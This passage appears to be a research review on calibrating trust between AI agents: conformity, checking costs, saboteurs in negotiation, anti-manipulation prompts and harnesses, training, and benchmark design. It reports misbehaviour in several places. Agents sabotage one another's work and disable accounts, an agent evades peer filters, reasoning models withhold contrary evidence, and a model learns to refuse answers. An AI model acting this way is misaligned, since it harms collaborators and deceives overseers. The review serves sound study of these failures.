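Anthropic found that groups improved as models became more intelligent, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Mythos 5's large lead supports Anthropic's finding, at least for the newest models.

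### Failing to speak and failing to believe

A group can fail these tasks through a lack of trust, when agents hear the decisive fact but don't act on it. It can also fail for a reason other than trust, when the agent who has the fact never mentions it.

Li and colleagues separated excessive doubt from failure to share facts on three tasks with GPT-4.1. Accuracy rose from 23% to 97% when they made every agent disclose all its facts at the start, but only to 47% when they told agents to share everything without forcing them to. The agents could use one another's facts well but had mostly failed to mention them, so excessive doubt explains little of the failure for this model.

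Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model that includes both failures. It uses three rates:

- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is how often an agent that does this also adopts the answer privately.
- γ is how strongly open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, after subtracting the times it moves them away from it.

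Suppose only a few agents start out right. In each round, their number is multiplied by about:

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The second term counts agents who go along with the majority and come to believe it, and the third counts those whom open dissent wins over. The correct minority grows only if c is below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the critical rate of withholding disagreement is 0.375. If agents withhold their disagreement 30% of the time, the minority grows by 6% a round. At 50%, it shrinks by 10%. If dissent changes minds for the worse as often as for the better, γ is zero and the minority can't grow, however often its members speak.

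Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by comparing agents' public statements with their private answers. Groups generally gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate exceeded the critical rate, though the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks. Forcing agents to always withhold nearly eliminated the gain. Forbidding withholding helped only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the other three models' public statements already matched their private answers.

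Models that reason before answering voiced disagreement more readily, but they tended to share evidence for their own answer, withhold evidence against it, and privately adopt the majority's answer. Switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful. Developers who want groups of agents to pool their knowledge therefore have to change what agents disclose as well as whom they believe.

### What agents pay to check a partner

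Charging agents to check each other's claims measures doubt more directly. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) put four agents in an escape game where the team needs a four-part password and each agent knows one part. In every round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to check another agent's part, or volunteer a full password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents who escape keep their remaining coins.

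Three agents ran on the model Chen was testing, and the fourth followed a script that made it reliable or unreliable. Because some models are more cautious than others, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. If the agents with memory checked less, Chen took the difference as a measure of the trust they had formed.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | When the partner was always right | When the partner was wrong in the first game only |
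|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when the partner was reliable. When the partner made one early error, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not cut its checks. GPT-5.1's reduction shrank by about a third and Opus 4.6's by about a fifth, while Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it did with a reliable partner. When the partner was right for three games and then failed twice, Opus and Sonnet partly lost the trust they had formed and began checking more again.

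Some models also targeted their checks better than others. After a partner made an early error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at that partner, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team, including agents that had never been wrong.

Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and the timing of errors mattered more than their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner when it failed in the first two games, but only 24% when it failed in the first and fifth, even though the second error was more recent in that case. An agent that only counted errors would not behave this way. Two failures in a row might reasonably suggest that something has broken, but the partner then played nine games without failing, which was evidence to the contrary.

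Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash never learned to trust any other agent, and they did worst in every version of the game. When the partner sometimes failed, they survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Only 1% of their deaths came from a wrong password, and the rest happened because nobody volunteered. This shows that constant checking can fail to keep an agent safe. It doesn't prove that distrust caused the deaths, because the game is designed to penalize hesitation and a small model may hesitate for reasons other than distrust.

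The other rankings depended on the partner. With a reliable partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 3.8 coins per game and Sonnet kept 3.1. When the partner failed in the first two games, Gemini kept 1.9 and Sonnet kept 2.7. Chen concludes that no single trust policy is best. Each condition had only five or ten runs, so the differences between models are rough estimates.

### Checks that could not change the decision

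Chen's game doesn't show exactly how much checking would have been right. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, designed 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best choice. In each one, a model made three decisions in a row about relying on, checking or helping an imperfect partner, with all the costs and probabilities stated.

GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97% of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62%. Unnecessary checks were a common mistake. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to check, Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of all the unnecessary checks could not have helped, because no result could have changed what the model should do next.

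In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced expected later losses by only 0.046.

Models also bought too much protection. The cheapest choice was to keep an ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one that paid for performance after it failed. Sonnet 5 and Gemini instead chose the performance contract after a success and a still more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they were too suspicious to begin with.

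Too much protection can prevent an agent from learning whom to trust. In a route-planning scenario, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve both advisers' routes. Reserving both had a slightly lower cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but it revealed only that at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which lowered the expected cost over all three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sol always made the better long-run choice, Sonnet 5 made it once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

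### Finding the saboteur without getting a deal

Even well-directed suspicion may bring no benefit. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested this with a framework called TASMAN. Five agents negotiated twenty projects in a row, and one of them secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the saboteur couldn't block it alone. Every project had at least one deal that met all four honest agents' minimum terms.

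After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted one another and carried the scores into the next one. In the main setting, the saboteur had the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in agreement when one or two of the honest agents were told to bargain hard. "Own scores" are scores the agents worked out using their own criteria.

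| Trust scores given to the agents | Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | Grok 4.1 Fast, two | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 47.0% |
| Own scores | 45.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 47.0% |
| Own scores, with advice on using them | 68.5% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 for everyone, with the same advice | 49.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 41.5% |

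Many negotiations failed by a single vote. An honest agent had proposed terms that every honest agent could accept, but a hard bargainer voted no alongside the saboteur. This happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with two hard bargainers. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but almost never realised that this made its vote decisive. One wrongly reasoned that the saboteur's likely refusal meant "the deal's failure regardless of my vote".

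With one hard bargainer, advice on how to use the scores raised agreement among Grok agents by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how they calculated trust. These gains occurred even when the agents used the same scores they had formed without advice. Gemini agents formed more accurate scores than Grok agents but gained less from them, because they usually ignored the scores when casting the deciding vote.

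### Suspicion without evidence

The saboteur in TASMAN was real, but Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes agents that punished an innocent agent. In the AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers share a group chat, twelve agents built a computer game together. Each secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a 1 had to sneak a reference to an egg into the game. The others could vote out a suspect for the day.

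Technical problems had kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, which made the others wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and "found" the word EGG in the pattern of blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written. The group voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which was never a saboteur.

A six-sided die gave each agent a one in six chance of being a saboteur that day. If a determined search would find a suspicious pattern in almost any script, finding one doesn't change that chance. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.6 did get an egg past the group by drawing a shape that the agents' word filters couldn't detect.

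Anthropic saw agents mistake conflicting instructions for hostility. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling accounts and shutting down one another's work. Mythos 5 agents agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents that made peace had worked out that the others were following different instructions.

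### Can one setting for trust fix both failures?

Anthropic argues that turning "a simple dial" towards trust or doubt can't fix both too much trust and too much doubt. An agent that trusts less will do better against a lying scout, but will be less willing to accept a fact that only one colleague knows. People avoid this trade-off by trusting conditionally. Courts, for example, discount testimony from witnesses who have something to gain, but still protect a lone witness.

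*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that asking models to reason step by step made them less likely to abandon a right answer when their peers were wrong, but also less likely to correct a wrong answer when their peers were right. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) found that models were poor at resisting misinformation and at using their peers' help to fix mistakes. A model that makes both kinds of error needs to get better at telling which claims to trust, and trusting all of them less won't achieve that.

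TASMAN comes closest to a direct test. Sarker and colleagues gave agents the same advice but fixed every trust score at 0.5. Agreement was lower than with the agents' own scores in every condition they compared. For Grok, it was 17 to 19.5 points lower when agents had chosen their own criteria. The researchers tried only one fixed score, so a different one might have produced higher agreement.

Other results suggest that the argument is too strong. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of three agents debated questions after reading an extra passage. When all three had read a false passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 28 percentage points. The warning did no measurable harm when the passage was true. Perhaps this was because the agents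 could attempt the questions without the passage, whereas in a hidden-profile task an agent can learn what its colleague knows only from what the colleague tells it.

It's also unclear whether agents in a hidden-profile task should trust each other more or less, since believing the lone dissenter means doubting everyone else. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to be contrary, accuracy rose from 23% to 49%. With two contrary agents it was 34%, and with three it was 24%. So some extra doubt, when aimed at an early consensus, helped with the problem that Anthropic expects doubt to worsen. Forced disclosure also fixed most of the problem for GPT-4.1 without changing how much the agents trusted one another.

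Doubt can't supply missing facts. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that adding observers with no first-hand evidence made groups less likely to agree on a liar's false answer, but the groups ended up uncertain instead of reaching the right answer.

Anthropic is therefore right that applying one level of trust to every source is a poor substitute for telling sources apart. But reducing excessive trust doesn't always increase excessive doubt, since Mythos 5 did best at both finding the liar and solving hidden-profile tasks.

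### When less trust would still help

A lower general level of trust makes sense for an agent if wrongly believing a claim is nearly always worse than wrongly doubting one. Suppose an agent pays invoices, and suppliers' agents sometimes tell it that a supplier's bank details have changed. Acting on a false message loses $5,000, while ignoring a true one leads to a $20 late fee. By the threshold rule, the agent should act only if it is more than 99.6% sure. Even if 98% of the messages are true, believing them all would cost an average of $100 per message, while ignoring them all would cost $19.60.

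Demanding the same 99.6% certainty of warnings would be very costly, because a warning can be worth acting on even when it is probably false, like the report of a leak in the shared warehouse. Suppose another agent writes that a thief has taken over a supplier's account. Ignoring a true warning loses $5,000, and pausing payment because of a false one costs $20. If half of such warnings are true, an agent that heeds them all loses an average of $10 per warning, while one that demands 99.6% certainty ignores them all and loses an average of $2,500.

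In both cases, the agent should not pay when in doubt, even though this means disbelieving the first message and acting on the second. A developer can therefore often get the benefit of lower trust by making the agent more reluctant to take a particular costly action, whoever suggests it.

Lower trust also helps an agent that overestimates everyone's honesty by about the same amount. If it thinks 90% of claims are true when only 60% are, and it can't tell which speakers are reliable, lowering all its estimates will improve its decisions. But a developer could easily lower them too far, because losses from distrust are harder to see. The accounts will show a payment to a thief, but usually not a good offer that the agent turned down.

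## How can agents be trained to doubt the right claims?

Developers can try to make an agent more discerning by changing its instructions, the software around it or the model itself. Changing the instructions takes almost no time or money, so many developers will start there.

### Instructions to re-check

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested a prompt they call evidence-gated revision. It instructs a model to treat insistence, repetition, claimed expertise and reports that others agree as reasons to re-check an answer but not to change it. If someone offers a specific argument or fact, the model should rework the problem and change its answer only if the argument holds up. If someone disagrees without giving a reason, the model should ask for one.

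The pressure in this experiment came from simulated users, not from other agents. Each model answered exam questions, and a scripted user then pushed it towards a different answer. The user was right in some conversations and wrong in others, but used nearly the same words in both.

Without the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to 97% of users who claimed authority and were wrong, and to 99% of those who were right. With the prompt, it gave in to 11% and 38% respectively, so it rejected most valid corrections as well as most false ones. If accepting a false correction is as bad as rejecting a valid one, the prompt helps Llama only when fewer than about 59% of the corrections it receives are valid.

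To distinguish better judgement from greater stubbornness, Basta and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of right users it gives in to) − z(share of wrong users it gives in to)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that gives in to 84% of right users and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1. A model that gives in to 50% of right users and 16% of wrong ones has the same d′, because it gives in less often but is no better at telling right users from wrong ones.

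The prompt reliably raised d′ for only one of the three models tested with it, Llama. Even for Llama, it worked better than a simple warning not to agree too readily only when the user cited a textbook. GPT-6 Luna gave in less to both right and wrong users but got no better at telling them apart. Ministral 3B gave in about as often as before. The test may have understated the prompt's value, because the scripted users never answered when a model asked for their reasons.

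The prompt also tells models to accept facts that only the user could know about their own situation. This makes sense when a user mentions an allergy, but a counterparty's claims about its costs, rival offers and boss's orders also concern facts that only it could know. A developer who adapted the prompt for bargaining would have to remove that exemption.

Prompts have had similar effects when the pressure comes from peers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open models answer questions alone, then again after hearing that several peers agreed on a different answer. They tested five prompts that demanded an immediate answer. On a test of broad knowledge, the strongest of these prompts made models keep a right answer against wrong peers 7.9 percentage points more often, but accept a right answer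 from peers 15.3 points less often.

The researchers wrote one of the five prompts specifically to avoid this trade-off, instructing models to favour neither their own answer nor the majority's and to change only for a reason they could name. This prompt gained 4.9 points and lost 10.7. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a confident peer who is wrong looks just like one who is right, so a prompt's wording alone can't show a model which one it is facing.

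Asking models to work through the question before answering did better, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. In those subjects, it improved resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of right ones by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference to either. An agent can't derive a platform's round limit, so reasoning more about the van seller's message probably wouldn't help much. Hussain and Nielbo expect looking up the answer to help where reasoning doesn't, but they haven't tested this.

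A second experiment by Basta and colleagues gave more encouraging results about rules. Customer-support agents were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity, and their instructions described that message as authoritative. Five of the seven models never made the change without confirmation, in 960 conversations each, and still carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. Llama was one of the five, although it had given in to nearly every user on the exam questions. Ministral 3B broke the policy in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the user had claimed authority.

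These agents had no special prompt about evidence, but they did have what Hart would call a rule of recognition, which identified the source that settled the question. The experiment used only one kind of request, and nobody forged the system message. Still, telling a bargaining agent that only the platform's rules page can change the limit may work better than telling it to be sceptical.

### A separate rating of the advice

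A developer can also change how an agent processes a message. *Under the Influence* describes a test in which agents had to find a safe download, choose the best deal in an online marketplace or pick the right software fix. A second agent gave them good or bad advice. On average, the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded in 71% of tasks without advice, 91% with good advice and 31% with bad advice.

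The models could often recognise bad advice when the researchers asked them to rate it. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave the recommended actions an average of 0.54 when the advice was good and −0.47 when it was bad. But they often failed to use this judgement when choosing what to do. The researchers therefore built a "vigilance harness", software that makes the judgement part of every decision:

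1. One query to the model reads the adviser's message and extracts only the action it recommends.
2. A separate query, which never includes the message, rates the situation that this action would lead to. The rating, v, runs from −1 to 1.
3. Another query, which includes neither the message nor the rating, chooses what the agent would do on its own.
4. Ordinary code uses v to update λ, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how well-meaning the adviser is.
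5. If the adviser's action differs from the agent's own choice, the agent follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, the agent's usual success rate without advice.

The update in step 4 uses Bayes' rule to calculate P, the probability that the adviser is well-meaning given the rating, and then moves λ part of the way towards it:

P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

new λ = λ + α|v|(P − λ)

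The researchers set α, which controls the speed of the update, to 0.5. Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and the recommended action gets a rating of −0.8. P is then 0.1, and λ falls to 0.34. A rating of 0.8 would raise λ to 0.66. An agent that normally succeeds 70% of the time would ignore the adviser in both cases.

| Protection | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
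| A warning that the advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness raised success under bad advice by 36.4 points, twice the warning's 18.1. It lowered success under good advice by 17.2 points, compared with 15.6 for the warning. Good advice had added about 20 points to what the agents achieved alone, but with the harness it added less than 3. These figures don't support the claim in *Under the Influence* that the harness largely retains the benefits of good advice.

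The formula helps explain why. λ starts at 0.5 and can't rise above 0.75 after one suggestion, however good the rating. An agent with a τ of 0.7 would follow the adviser only if the rating were above about 0.89, and an agent with a τ of 0.8 would always ignore a first suggestion. Setting τ to 0.5 for every model made the agents more open, but success with good advice rose only to 76%, while success with bad advice fell to 53%.

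The harness also used more tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for) than the warning did, and it depends on accurate ratings. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models rated harmful moves less accurately, and the simple warning protected better against bad advice than the harness did.

### What the harness would do with a changed rule

The van seller's claim would cause a different problem, because it affects whether the buyer's agent should make its best offer now. The harness rates that offer without the seller's message, so it would use the published limit of six and rate the offer poorly. It would then lower its estimate of the seller, even if the seller's warning was honest. Including the message in the rating query could be worse, because a false limit would make the offer look good.

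A designer could instead rate the offer under both limits and weight the ratings by p, the probability that the claim is true:

v = p × (rating if the limit is four) + (1 − p) × (rating if the limit is six)

In the earlier example, making the best offer now would save the buyer $40 if the limit were four and cost $15 if it were six. If $50 counts as 1 on the rating scale, the ratings are 0.8 and −0.3. The combined rating is positive when p is above 0.27, the same cutoff as under the threshold rule, so the agent could act on the combined rating directly.

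The harness has no way to estimate p. To do so, it would need evidence such as the platform's notices and the seller's past claims. It should also stop using v to judge the seller, because whether an early offer would pay off is weak evidence of the seller's honesty. Instead, it should update λ only when the platform's records show whether the claim was true.

### Training on good and bad persuasion

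The remaining option is to train the model itself. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn. A reply earned points for being correct and for leading to correct answers later in the debate. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. They trained some models only on examples of resisting a wrong answer, some only on examples of accepting a right one, and some on a balanced mix.

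| Training of Llama 3.1 70B | Kept a right answer when challenged | Accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% |

Training on resistance alone made the model almost stop accepting corrections, and didn't help it keep right answers on this test. In some runs, the model learned to refuse to answer questions. Llama 3.1 is an old model, but the balanced version got better at both keeping right answers and accepting corrections, which most prompts tested since then have not done.

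However, this method has a weakness when the claim is about a rule. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues analysed a smaller balanced model and found that it changed its answer mainly when it already assigned the other answer a higher probability. That works for trivia, where a model has often learned something relevant. But a bargaining agent would need other evidence to judge a claim about a round limit, such as the speaker's record.

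Later researchers gave models such records. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* describes quiz contests in which a model could see how often each peer had agreed with it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers produced the best accuracy of the methods tested, but it also made the models' accuracy depend more on what their peers said.

### Learning which peer to trust

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to answer mathematics problems after seeing the answers of two peers, one of which had always been right in earlier rounds. They rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. It reached 73% accuracy overall, but only 5% when both peers were wrong. When the reliable and unreliable peers swapped roles, its accuracy fell only to 62%. The model had learned to rely on its peers' current answers but made little use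 of their records.

The researchers' alternative, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task in two. The model first sees only its peers' answers from earlier rounds and names the most trustworthy peer. It then sees the new question, the peers' new answers, and its own note about whom to trust. During training, it earns one reward for naming the right peer and another for answering correctly.

In the harder version of the main test, one of four peers was always right and the others argued fluently for wrong answers. After Epistemic Context Learning, Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 82% of general-knowledge questions correctly when it saw only the peers' answers. A version trained without the peers' records got 70%, and a model about eight times its size got 76% with neither the training nor the records. On harder science questions, the training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 48% to 68%.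 The tests had only 90 general-knowledge questions and 40 science questions.

Some of the improvement came from splitting the task. Without any training, Qwen3-4B got 84% of the general questions right when it followed the same two steps. Training mattered more for Qwen3-8B, which improved from 70% to 83%. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers didn't train, answered all 40 science questions correctly.

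The split also prevented a shortcut. When Qwen2.5-3B saw the records and the new answers together and earned the same reward for naming the reliable peer, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 73% to 62%. Zhou and colleagues found that it had learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the new answers instead of using the records.

Qwen3-4B named the reliable peer 97% of the time on the general questions but only 53% on the science questions. The records listed each peer's answers but not which were correct, so the model had to work that out itself. An agent on a trading platform could have an easier task if the platform's logs showed which of a seller's past claims were true.

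Relying on a peer's record can mislead an agent when a previously reliable peer starts giving wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this by making the trusted peer answer the new question incorrectly. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the general questions fell from 98% to 67% when it had named one trusted peer, and from 97% to 47% when it had written a free-form summary of all the peers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 88% to 79% after it had named a peer, perhaps because it checked that peer's answer more carefully.

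The researchers take these drops as evidence that the models were using the records. That is reasonable, but a dishonest seller could exploit this reliance on records by telling the truth in several small sales and then lying about the limit in a large one.

Adding the model's own independent answer to the second step raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 35% to 55% on science questions where every peer was wrong. But the same model scored 73% with no records, so misplaced trust was still lowering its accuracy. An agent that can't work out a rule for itself would need an outside check instead, such as reading the platform's rules page before making any unusually large commitment.

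### A training set for rule claims

These training experiments used questions with fixed answers. Training agents to judge claims about shared rules requires different examples, because the right response depends on what the speaker stands to gain and what evidence the agent can get. A training set could cover every combination of these two factors with true and false claims and honest and dishonest speakers.

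| What the speaker wants | The agent can read the platform's record | The agent can't reach the platform |
|---|---|---|
| To be believed whether or not the claim is true, like the van seller | Follow the record if checking is worth the cost | Weigh the odds and the stakes, and consider a compromise bid |
| To be believed only if the claim is true, like a partner on a shared dataset | Accept the claim, but check before doing anything hard to undo | Act on the claim in a way it can undo |

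Each training message should appear in versions that differ only in whether the platform really changed the rule. If false claims were always pushier than true ones, the model could learn to detect pushiness and miss polite lies. Some messages should state the new rule, and others should take it for granted.

A notice should sometimes be missing because the agent's connection failed and sometimes because the platform never changed the rule, so that the model learns to treat the two cases differently.

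Other examples should involve several agents that repeat a claim from one source. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* reports that agreement among peers changed models' answers more than a peer's position of authority did, so false corroboration may be especially persuasive. The examples should also include sellers that lie after a long record of honesty and sellers that tell the truth despite a poor record.

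When the agent can't reach the platform, the true and false versions of a message look identical to it, so a trainer shouldn't penalize it just because a reasonable decision turned out badly. In a simulation, the trainer knows how often such claims are true and can instead score each decision by its expected loss.

Training on equal numbers of true and false claims would create another problem. If half the van sellers' messages were true, acting on all of them would be better than ignoring them all, because the threshold for acting is only 0.27. An agent trained on those odds might still act on every message on a platform where only 15% are true. It would then lose an average of $12.76 per message, compared with $5.97 if it ignored them all. The proportion of true claims should therefore vary during training, and the agent should get evidence about that proportion, such as the platform's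 published history of rule changes.

### Choosing what to reward

If a developer worried about fraud trained an agent only on false claims, the agent could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Nothing in training would reward it for reading the record, considering the speaker's motives or recognising a true claim. It could then refuse real rule changes, much as the model trained only to resist persuasion rejected most valid corrections.

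Rewarding profit may not avoid this. An agent loses money both by believing lies and by rejecting true claims, but it can also make money in ways unrelated to judging claims. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training on bargaining profit made a model less honest without making it consistently more sceptical. The most profitable behaviour also depends on the counterparties in the training set. If only 10% of sellers lied about the limit, and the agent could neither check nor compromise, it would earn the most by believing every seller, so it would have no reason to learn to tell liars from honest sellers.

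Developers could add a separate reward for judging claims accurately. Before each bid, the agent would state the probability that the claim is true, and the trainer would compare this with the simulation's record:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − truth)²

Suppose an agent states the probability that a claim is true and receives a reward of 1 − (stated probability − truth)², where truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If 34% of claims are true and the agent has no other evidence, always stating 0.34 earns it about 0.78 on average. Always stating 0 earns it only 0.66, so the agent does worse by disbelieving every claim. It can earn more than 0.78 on average only by finding evidence that separates true claims from false ones.

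This reward doesn't ensure that the agent will act sensibly on its estimate, so the trainer would still need to score the decision. It also can't make up for a badly chosen training set. If every claim in the set were false, an agent that always stated 0 would earn the maximum reward.

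## How should an agent's scepticism be tested?

After training an agent to judge claims about rules, a developer needs to know whether it can tell true claims from false ones. As in training, if all the test claims were false, an agent could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, and its profits would be a poor guide to its judgement.

### What existing benchmarks can show

Many negotiation benchmarks have language models bargain with one another, so a good result may reflect an agent's skill or its opponent's weakness. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, which avoids this problem by giving every model the same simulated counterparts. Thirteen models each bargained over prices 1,800 times. Formulas set a counterpart's offers from its hidden price limit, urgency and temperament, and from the bidding so far. A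 language model then writes the message that accompanies each offer, so the wording never affects the price offered.

When a deal was possible, twelve of the thirteen models reached one at least 93% of the time, but they captured only 52% to 69% of the available gain. All thirteen earned 1 to 6 percentage points less when the counterpart's tone gave real clues about its temperament than when it gave few. For nine of them, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that ignored the tone should have done about equally well in both cases, so the models seem to have reacted to it in ways that lowered their earnings.

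In TERMS-Bench, both sides know the protocol, so the rules are never in doubt. The counterpart's messages convey warmth or pressure, not information about the round limit.

Opponents' mistakes can also distort a ranking. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. One was Secret Mafia, in which two of the six players secretly work together to eliminate the rest. The top-ranked agent among those built on small models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. Their errors ended 61 of those games. For the top models, games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the expected eight to twelve. An agent could therefore climb the ranking by making legal moves while others failed.

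A test of rule claims could go wrong in a similar way. If the buyer's agent submits an invalid bid in round four, it loses the van just as an agent that disbelieved the seller would. Researchers should therefore count invalid bids separately.

Some older benchmarks included manipulative players. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six GPT-4 agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. The groups reached a successful deal 81% of the time when every agent was told to compromise. This fell to 63% when one agent was told to sabotage the talks, and to 58% when it was also told to target a specific party. Each setup was run only twenty times. The saboteur was told to isolate another party by pushing deals that party would oppose, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how agents handle false claims. GPT-4 is also now mainly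 of historical interest.

### A proposed test for rule claims

None of these benchmarks varies the features that should determine whether an agent believes a rule claim. The following design, which is a proposal and not an existing benchmark, would vary four of them independently:

- **Truth:** whether the platform has really changed the rule.
- **Checking:** whether the agent can look up the rule for free, for a price or not at all.
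- **Interest:** whether the speaker would gain if the agent believed a false claim.
- **Source:** whether the claim comes from a peer or through the channel authorised to announce changes.

There are 24 combinations. In the van example, the buyer's agent starts with a published limit of six rounds, and after round three it receives a message that the limit is now four. A fixed program makes the seller's bids, as in TERMS-Bench, so that only the message and the agent's options for checking it differ between runs. To vary the speaker's interest, the message could come from the seller or from another buyer's agent with no stake in the sale. The platform's interest could also be varied by having it earn a bonus for quick sales or charge a flat fee. Charging for checks also shows how much the agent trusts each speaker, as it did in Chen's escape game.

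Suppose, as before, that missing the van costs the buyer $40, making the best offer too early costs $15, and the platform shortens 5% of negotiations. The table shows the best response when a check costs $8 and no compromise bid is available.

| Message that the limit is now four | If 10% of sellers make the false claim | If 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| From the seller, and the rules page is free to read | Read the page | Read the page |
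| From the seller, and a check costs $8 | Pay for the check | Ignore the message |
| From the seller, and no check is possible | Act as though the limit is four | Ignore the message |
| From the platform, about this negotiation | Follow the new limit | Follow the new limit |
| From the platform, about another negotiation | Keep to six | Keep to six |

An agent with one fixed level of suspicion can't give the best response to the seller on both platforms.

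In the last row, a false claim reaches the agent through the authorised channel. This can happen only by mistake or misuse, because the limit normally becomes four when the platform announces it. The test could use a notice about another sale or one that the platform has since withdrawn. Either would test whether the agent reads a notice carefully once it has recognised the sender.

Varying everything independently also means that sellers and disinterested agents make false claims equally often. A speaker's motive then predicts nothing, so an agent gains nothing by sensibly distrusting the seller. Researchers could run every combination equally often to learn how the agent behaves in each, then weight the results by how common each combination would be on a particular platform. As in training, the agent would need to see the platform's record, and the researchers would vary that record.

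The test should include false claims that urge caution, such as a claim that the platform has suspended the negotiation. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that making agents more cautious can make them easier to stop with invented warnings. The problem was particularly clear for Gemini 3 Flash, whose performance on ordinary tasks stayed stable, so a test without false warnings could have missed it.

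### Separating good judgement from caution

Suppose a trusting agent accepts 90% of the true claims in the test and 60% of the false ones, while a wary agent accepts 50% and 20%. If half the claims are true, both agents are right 65% of the time. A developer who counted only the false claims would think the wary agent three times as safe.

The measure that Basta and colleagues used, d′, shows which agent is better at telling true claims from false ones. Here it is z for the share of true claims accepted minus z for the share of false ones. Signal detection theory also measures how ready an agent is to believe claims in general, using a second number called the criterion, c:

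c = −½ × [z(share of true claims accepted) + z(share of false claims accepted)]

The trusting agent has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03, and the wary agent has a d′ of 0 − (−0.84), or about 0.84. So the wary agent is worse at telling true claims from false ones. It accepts fewer false claims because its criterion is higher, at 0.42 compared with −0.77. A positive criterion means an agent is reluctant to accept claims.

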